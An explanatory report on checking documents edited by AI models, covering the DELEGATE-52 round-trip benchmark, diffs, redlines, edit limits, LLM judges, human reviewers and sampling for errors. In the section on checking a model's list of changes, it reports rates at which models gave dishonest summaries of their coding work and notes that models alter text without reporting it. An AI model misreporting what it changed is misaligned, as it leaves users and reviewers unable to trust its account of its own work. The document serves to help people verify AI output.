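*Reviser* (2026) compared models that rewrite the whole text with models that write only the changes, all trained on the same data. When the task was to make biased wording neutral, the rewriting models scored 49.0 and 57.2 on a common measure of editing quality, depending on their size, while the models that wrote only the changes scored 66.5 and 68.7. Copying the text unedited would have scored 69.1, so the rewriting models lost points mainly by changing words they should have kept. However, they were better at correcting grammar, and the other models sometimes did well because they changed very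 little. All these models were far smaller than the ones behind chatbots.

### What a text diff shows

A diff of the two memos would list the changed growth rate along with every harmless change, with nothing to distinguish them. If the model moved a paragraph, a simple diff shows a deletion and an addition, and the reader has to compare the two copies to find an altered digit. Comparing word by word instead of line by line helps with small edits but not with thorough rewording.

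In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) had a model reword 80 short passages while keeping one sentence in each unchanged. Outside that sentence, the typical rewrite matched 19% of the original's word sequences, so a diff would have marked most of the passage as changed.

### Comparison by meaning

Comparison by meaning reports only the differences that change the content. In a recipe, changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" leaves the amount the same, but changing it to "800 g" quadruples it. Counting changed characters makes the first edit look larger, because it takes four character changes and the second takes one.

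A program can compare recipes by meaning. A parser first turns each recipe into structured data, such as an ingredient, a quantity and a unit. A second function then converts the units and compares the entries regardless of their order.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a parser and a scoring function for each of 52 fields of work. The score for a recipe is

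0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips,

where each part ranges from 0 to 1. If all ingredients counted equally, one wrong quantity among ten would lower the score by at most 4 percentage points, even if it ruined the dish. The score is therefore better at showing how much of a document survived than how serious the damage is.

### The round-trip test

Laban and colleagues used these parsers in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they published in April 2026. It has 310 work environments from fields such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words, several editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks don't require.

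The benchmark uses a round-trip test, which asks for an edit and then for its reverse, and compares the result with the original. One environment uses the accounting ledger of a nonprofit:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges the files into one ledger in date order.
3. A program parses the original and the merged ledger and scores their similarity.

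Nobody has to write a correct answer for each task, because a perfect model would return the original. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, for 20 edits in all, each starting from the previous result. They tested 19 models, released between late 2024 and March 2026. These are some of the scores:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
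| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. The ranking could not have been predicted from a short test, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

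The researchers rated a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models meeting the standard. Models generally did better with code and repetitive, structured records than with ordinary prose.

### How the damage accumulates

Most of the loss came from a few bad edits, although the averages look like a gradual decline. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Such drops occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A user could therefore see several good results in a row and then lose a large part of the document in the next edit.

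Weaker models mostly deleted content. Missing items made up 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, and a reader might notice that the document was shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missing items made up only 22–27%. The rest of their loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice.

Longer documents degraded more. In a test with five fields, GPT-5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of about 750 words and 59.9% on documents about ten times as long.

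The loss per edit shrank over time. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing content at its initial rate, it would have finished with 72% (0.968¹⁰) instead of 80.9%. Repetition may partly explain this, because most environments had fewer than ten tasks and the researchers reused them. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1% when it repeated one task throughout and 66.9% when the tasks varied.

### Why general similarity measures missed the damage

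Writing 52 parsers took a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace them. They tried character comparison, word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges on 9,851 results. GPT-5.4 as a judge came closest to the parsers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.634, which means it captured about 40% of the variance (0.634 squared).

The researchers said that general measures captured at most 25% of the variance in a harder subset of the results. This subset was about half the total and included only edited documents within 20% of the original's length. The judge's correlation there was 0.474, or 22% of the variance. Many of the other results were cut short or empty, which are easy to identify as bad with any measure.

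Character and word comparisons marked documents down for harmless changes in wording or format. Embeddings and LLM judges gave damaged documents high scores because these still looked much like the originals. This test treats the parsers' scores as correct, so if a parser missed an error, a judge that caught it would appear wrong.

### How far the results apply to everyday editing

The round-trip test works only with reversible edits, so it excludes some common requests, such as shortening a paragraph or improving its style. Many of the tasks in DELEGATE-52 reorganize a whole document. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at splitting, merging and classifying content than at making local changes to the text, so a single request to shorten a memo's opening is probably less risky than the tasks in DELEGATE-52.

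The test may also overrate some models. A model that did nothing would get a perfect score, so the researchers had an LLM judge check whether the models attempted the task in 12,409 steps. They did so at least partly in 93.8% of the steps, but in 16.7% they did only part of it, and a partial edit is usually easier to reverse.

In the main test, models had no tools and returned whole files. The researchers also gave four models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. This lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. But the setup had no command for replacing a single passage. A model could do that with Python, but GPT-5.4 made about half its edits with the file-writing tool alone. The test therefore gives little evidence about agents with better editing tools. The choice of tools can affect scores a lot. Jiang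 and colleagues found in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 completed 67.1% of office-file tasks with one set of tools and 13.8% with another.

The researchers responded to discussion of their results in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (15 May 2026). They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody checks the work between edits, and said it does not measure how AI performs in actual workplaces. They also said commercial systems can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialized tools, but gave no measurements of how much these help.

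Newer models may do much better, since final scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% for a November 2024 model to 71.5% for one from March 2026. On NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, an undated leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 100% for preserving text, but Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, scores 99.7%, so the test is probably too easy to show much progress. It also has only 18 scenarios and doesn't replace a test of 20 successive edits.

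### Limiting what the model can change

The shops can avoid most of the problem by saving the old memo, giving the model the full text, and asking for only the new opening paragraph. Someone then pastes that paragraph into the saved file. Page two can't change because the model never returns it.

Agents can do something similar with a replace command, in which they quote the old text and supply the new. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested 640 edits to Python files that had changed since the agent read them. Edits located by line number were silently applied in the wrong place 99% of the time. For edits located by quoted text, the rate was about 2% or less, but that rate rose to 39% when an edit had several parts and the program accepted approximate matches, so exact matching is safer.

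A replace command that relies on exact matching fails if the model misquotes the old text, though the document is then left unchanged. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026), one small model's replace commands worked on only 10.9% of 64 edits to Wikipedia text. *RCBSF* (2026) found that without quoted text, a model revising contracts often changed unrelated clauses that contained similar keywords.

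A program can also enforce limits on each edit. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, had a model turn each request into a list of files it could change, a maximum number of changed lines and exact passages that had to survive. For a request to change a paper's title, the limits might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name. The researchers then planted unwanted changes to see which ones reached the final document:

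| Method | Requested edits completed | Planted faults in final documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing quoted text, no limits | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging the edit with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Limits written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Limits also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git worked in all 36 cases where the only difficulty was that the document had changed during the edit. In other cases, it accepted planted faults because they didn't conflict with other edits. The limits stopped every fault, but they were designed to stop faults of those kinds. All the documents were in LaTeX, a plain-text format for scientific papers, and the models were small.

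An edit can also stay within the limits and still be wrong. One model was supposed to change a heading but instead changed the same phrase in a hidden comment above it. The system accepted the edit because it altered only two lines and no protected text.

### Tracked changes and redlines

Word processors can also show what changed in a document by producing a redline, which is a copy with deletions crossed out and insertions underlined or colored. Lawyers use redlines to see what the other side changed in a contract.

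Track Changes in Microsoft Word records edits as someone makes them. Word can also compare two saved files and mark the differences. Comparing files is the safer check on a model's work, because tracking shows only edits made while it was on, and a newly generated file may contain no record of changes. The comparison should use the copy saved before the request and include any tables, footnotes and headers.

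In the memo, every mark outside the opening paragraph needs an explanation. The shops can reject those changes one by one and keep the new opening. If the model has reworded everything, it is usually quicker to return to the saved version and request a smaller edit.

After several edits, the shops should also compare the latest memo with the last version they fully checked. Comparing it only with the previous draft would miss an error introduced two drafts earlier.

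### Comparing figures before and after

When many words have changed, the shops can extract the figures from both memos and compare them separately:

| Item | Old memo | New memo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian sales, 2024 | 12,400 | 12.4 thousand | Same |
| Belgian sales, 2025 | 16,592 | 16,592 | Same |
| Belgian growth, 2025 | 34% | 43% | Changed |
| Year of Maes and Lindqvist's study | 2023 | None | Removed |

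This is a small version of what the parsers in DELEGATE-52 do, and it works no matter how much the model has reordered the text. The labels are necessary because a model could swap the Belgian and Dutch growth rates without changing the list of numbers. For a spreadsheet, the comparison should cover individual cells as well as totals, because two errors can cancel out in a total.

Such lists are most useful for contracts, where a changed amount or date can matter more than a page of new wording. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes an AI system for reviewing contract revisions that had trouble recognizing increased budgets and moved deadlines. A script can list both kinds of change without interpreting the clause.

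### Small words that change a claim

A comparison of figures won't notice if "roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent". Kaliutau planted one such change in each of the 80 passages and asked four LLM judges whether the new version kept the original meaning. The judges saw the change in an otherwise unaltered passage, then in a reworded one. They also saw the reworded passage with a checklist that told them to look for changes in certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change:

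| Judge | Only the planted change | Passage also reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording the surrounding text made every judge perform worse, even though the sentence with the planted change stayed the same. In one reworded passage, DeepSeek detected the change from "often" to "always" but rated it minor and approved it.

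The checklist helped a lot, but its false positive rate is uncertain. The test included no reworded passages known to preserve the meaning, so a judge that rejected all rewording would have scored well. Kaliutau also reviewed 24 passages and found that the rewriting had introduced other possible changes in meaning in 20 of them. The judges may sometimes have rejected a passage because of those changes. For important claims, Kaliutau recommends showing the original wording beside the edited sentence.

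### Checking the model's list of changes

A model can list its own changes, but the list may be incomplete or false. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's rates of dishonest summaries of coding work as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5. These rates are for code, so they don't show how often either model would misreport its changes to a memo.

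The list is still useful if someone compares it with a redline or diff made by ordinary software:

- If a change appears in both, the reader only has to decide whether it is acceptable.
- If it appears only in the redline, the model changed something without reporting it. The old wording should return unless there is a good reason for the change.
- If it appears only in the list, the model did not make the change it reported.

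If the model lists only "shortened the opening paragraph" for the memo, the new growth rate on page two belongs to the second group, and the shops should restore 34%.

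## What human reviewers catch and what checking costs

Software can look up references, search for quotations and list changed figures, but a person still has to settle the doubtful cases and decide whether the document is fit for its purpose. How well this works depends on whether reviewers actually check and whether they can recognize an error.

### What people say and what they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. An open question about whether they check what generative AI gives them drew 890 usable answers. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes. Only 13% said they always check, and 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

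*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded what 12 undergraduates did with answers from nine chatbots. The students had to judge how accurate each answer was, but nobody told them to use the references. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% on every system and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

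The two results are compatible because the survey measured how many people check answers, while the user study measured how often students opened references. If 75% of people check, but each of them checks only one answer in five, 15% of all answers are checked. The students could also have relied on what they already knew, which a count of clicks doesn't show. They had little reason to be careful, since a wrong answer to a question such as why leaves change color in the fall had no consequences for them. Twelve students are also too few to show how often other people open references. Survey respondents may claim to check more than they do.

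In the survey, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This habit misses errors that look normal, such as an invented study with a sensible title. Others didn't check because it would take too long. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

People check much more when the evidence is close at hand and checking is their task. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants assessed claims, with two evidence documents available for each. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

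### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested which kind of supporting information helps people find errors. A language model extracted five facts from each of three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers mixed in plausible wrong answers, so that about 30% were wrong. They had 162 people, in three groups of 54, judge each answer. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

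| Result | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the averages above them. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and 30% of answers are wrong, then

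right judgments = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3*d*

accepted answers = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2*d* − 1). For the explanation group, the difference is 0.808 − 0.865, or −0.057, so *d* is about 0.41.

Passages reduced the time per answer by 28%. People who used them caught at least as many errors as those with the full article but rejected more correct answers. Explanations saved even more time, but people who read them missed more than half the errors. This doesn't show in the share of right judgments, because most answers were correct and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the same rates applied, the explanation group would have missed the most errors and still had the highest share of right judgments, at 95% against 90% for people with the full article.

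For short facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people who had the full article did better than people who had explanations. Three passages may leave out part of what a summary depends on, so they are most useful for checking a single name or figure.

The experiment's design made it hard for explanations to help. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes still explained why an answer was wrong. They told participants only that a different AI would check the answer. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped participants more. The participants were also members of the public, who may have been less careful than people who work with such data.

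Explanations seem to do less harm when people can also see the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not lead people to accept more wrong answers in the study with two evidence documents per claim. Participants often used the documents to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

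A checking tool should therefore show people the evidence before its verdict. For the 34% growth in the bicycle shops' memo, the evidence is the two sales figures from the trade association's file and the formula for calculating growth from them. A note that the 34% "is consistent with industry data" reassures readers without giving them anything they can check.

### What a specialist notices

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a message from a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and worried about constant nausea. The AI system drafted a reply saying the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

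A general reader could study that draft carefully and find nothing wrong, because the advice about diet is plausible. The physician knew what to ask a woman of that age with those symptoms, and so noticed the missing question. Specialists can compare a document with similar cases they have seen. Other readers can find contradictions in the text, but they often don't know what is missing.

Even experts miss many errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They may have been less careful than usual because no real patient would receive the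 replies.

Reviewers have done much better with notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on such tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to notice than an omission in a plausible reply. The paper also notes that omissions are hard to find because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent.

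### Delegating without the expertise to check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant saw one of five kinds of supporting material:

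| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 47% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 42% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw arguments for and against rejected the most wrong answers, but only 53% of them, barely more than they would have by guessing. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain the differences in the last column. None of the explanations came close to making up for the missing expertise.

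Someone without the relevant expertise can still look up sources, search for quotations and recompute totals. The bicycle shops can confirm that a regulation exists and contains the sentence quoted in their memo, but they need a lawyer to say whether it applies to their cargo bikes. A specialist can also write the list of what the memo must cover, which takes less time than a full review.

### How much time checking takes

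The Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. AI drafts often were too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers warn that editing a draft could take longer than writing a reply. They measured how much editing the drafts would need, but have not yet measured how long it would take. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would help physicians substantially only if they needed to edit less than 30% of it.

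Other results are also mixed. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing them may offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world trials, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

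Delegation saves time only if requesting, checking and correcting the work takes less time than doing it. Suppose an employee of the bicycle shops would need six hours to write the memo. If checking the model's version takes two hours and correcting it takes one, using the model saves about three hours. If the employee has to repeat all the research to check the memo, using the model may save no time.

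### Whether checking can keep up

Three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will increasingly limit how much people can use AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More computing power and knowledge keep making it cheaper for AI to do a task.
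2. Checking the result takes experienced people, whose time is limited.
3. The range of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check.
4. Companies use unchecked work anyway if someone else bears the cost of its errors.
5. AI also takes over the junior work through which people used to become experts, so there are fewer good checkers later.

In their model, the cost of checking a task is

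*wt* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *S* the checker's experience and *t* the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. A programming error may appear within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to reveal itself. The economists count this delay as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout.

More experience makes checking faster but also raises wages. If checking speed is proportional to experience *S*, and wages are proportional to *S*^ζ, the cost of a check is proportional to *S*^(ζ − 1). With ζ = 1.5, a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so the check costs twice as much. With ζ = 0.5, the same checker earns only twice as much, so the check costs half as much. The conclusion that experts make checking more expensive therefore depends on the assumption that ζ is above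 1.

arXiv is a real case of output growing faster than the capacity to check it. Submissions have doubled in two years and moderators are struggling to keep up, Gault (2026) reports. arXiv responded by limiting how many papers an author can submit. It still received 42,000 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

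The second premise is weakest where software can do the checking. Reference lookups, quotation searches and file comparisons also get cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and call work "easy verification" when it is much easier to check than to understand fully, as with mathematical proofs. How much of a document is in this category varies a lot. The best reference checker described earlier would leave a person about 40 of every 1,000 arXiv references to review, while the rule-based provenance checker would leave about three-quarters of the results in AI-written papers.

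The economists also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two models can make the same errors. This is less of a problem when the checking model works from the source or the raw data.

The argument is strongest for judgments whose outcomes take a long time to appear. The shops can check the 34% against the association's file today, but they won't know for a year or more whether selling cargo bikes was a good decision.

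### Checking the costly items and sampling the rest

When there isn't time to check everything, the best approach is usually to check every item whose error would be costly and a random sample of the others. An individual check is worth doing if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the item is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss the error would cause and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the memo's growth figure is wrong, and the error would leave the shops with €20,000 of losses on unsold bikes. A check that catches 90% of errors is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 20,000, or €900, so it is easily worth €30 of an employee's time. If an error in a background remark would cost only €50, the same check would be worth €2.25.

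Sampling is most useful for large sets of similar items. Suppose the shops have a model sort 5,000 customer comments by topic. An employee checks 100 of them at random and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the labels is wrong, the probability of finding none in 100 is about

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The employee can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3%, which would still allow about 150 wrong labels.

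According to the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 items without an error. One error among the first 100 would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

This calculation assumes that the employee notices every error in the sample. If the detection rate is *d*, the limit becomes about 3/(*nd*). The detection rate was 41% for people who read explanations in the CSIRO experiment. At that rate, if the employee found no errors in 100 items, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

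### When sampling fails

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose one of the 5,000 comments reports a brake failure and the model filed it under "delivery". A random sample of 100 has a 2% chance of including that comment, and a sample of 1,000 has only a 20% chance. The shops should search all the comments for words such as "brake" and "injury" and read every match. For the same reason, a doctor should check every dose and allergy in a discharge summary.

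The sample also has to be random. If the employee checks the first 100 comments, they may all come from one shop. Checking suspicious comments is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the error rate.

An overall limit can also hide a problem in one group. If 40 of the 100 sampled comments are in Dutch and none has an error, the limit for Dutch comments is 3/40, or 7.5%. If the shops care about each language, they need a large enough sample from each. They also need a new sample whenever they change the model or its instructions.

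### Rules that make the signer responsible

Institutions increasingly make whoever signs the work responsible for checking it. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify in their court filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Scientific publishers also generally hold authors responsible for text written with AI.

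arXiv has a similar rule and set out its penalties in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that each author takes full responsibility for a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives invented references and leftover comments from a chatbot as examples of such evidence. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept the authors' papers before arXiv will.

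Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban may also give authors a strong reason to look for invented references but less reason to read their sources, because carelessness is easier to prove from an invented reference than from a real study that doesn't support the claim.

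In theory, such rules should increase checking, because they shift some of the consequences of errors to the people who could have prevented them. Some respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check because they are responsible for the results or because their employer requires it. But there is little evidence of how much the rules change behavior. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023, but cases kept increasing for years, and Charlotin, who tracks them, attributes the 2026 decline mostly to better models and tools. The Florida rule and arXiv's penalties are too recent for a good before-and-after comparison.

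A signature shows who is responsible but not what that person checked. In the Delaware fee dispute, for example, the lawyer responsible for the brief had left the citation check to others. Courts and employers could ask for a short record of each check, with the checker's name and the passage that supports the claim. A second person could then repeat a few randomly chosen checks.
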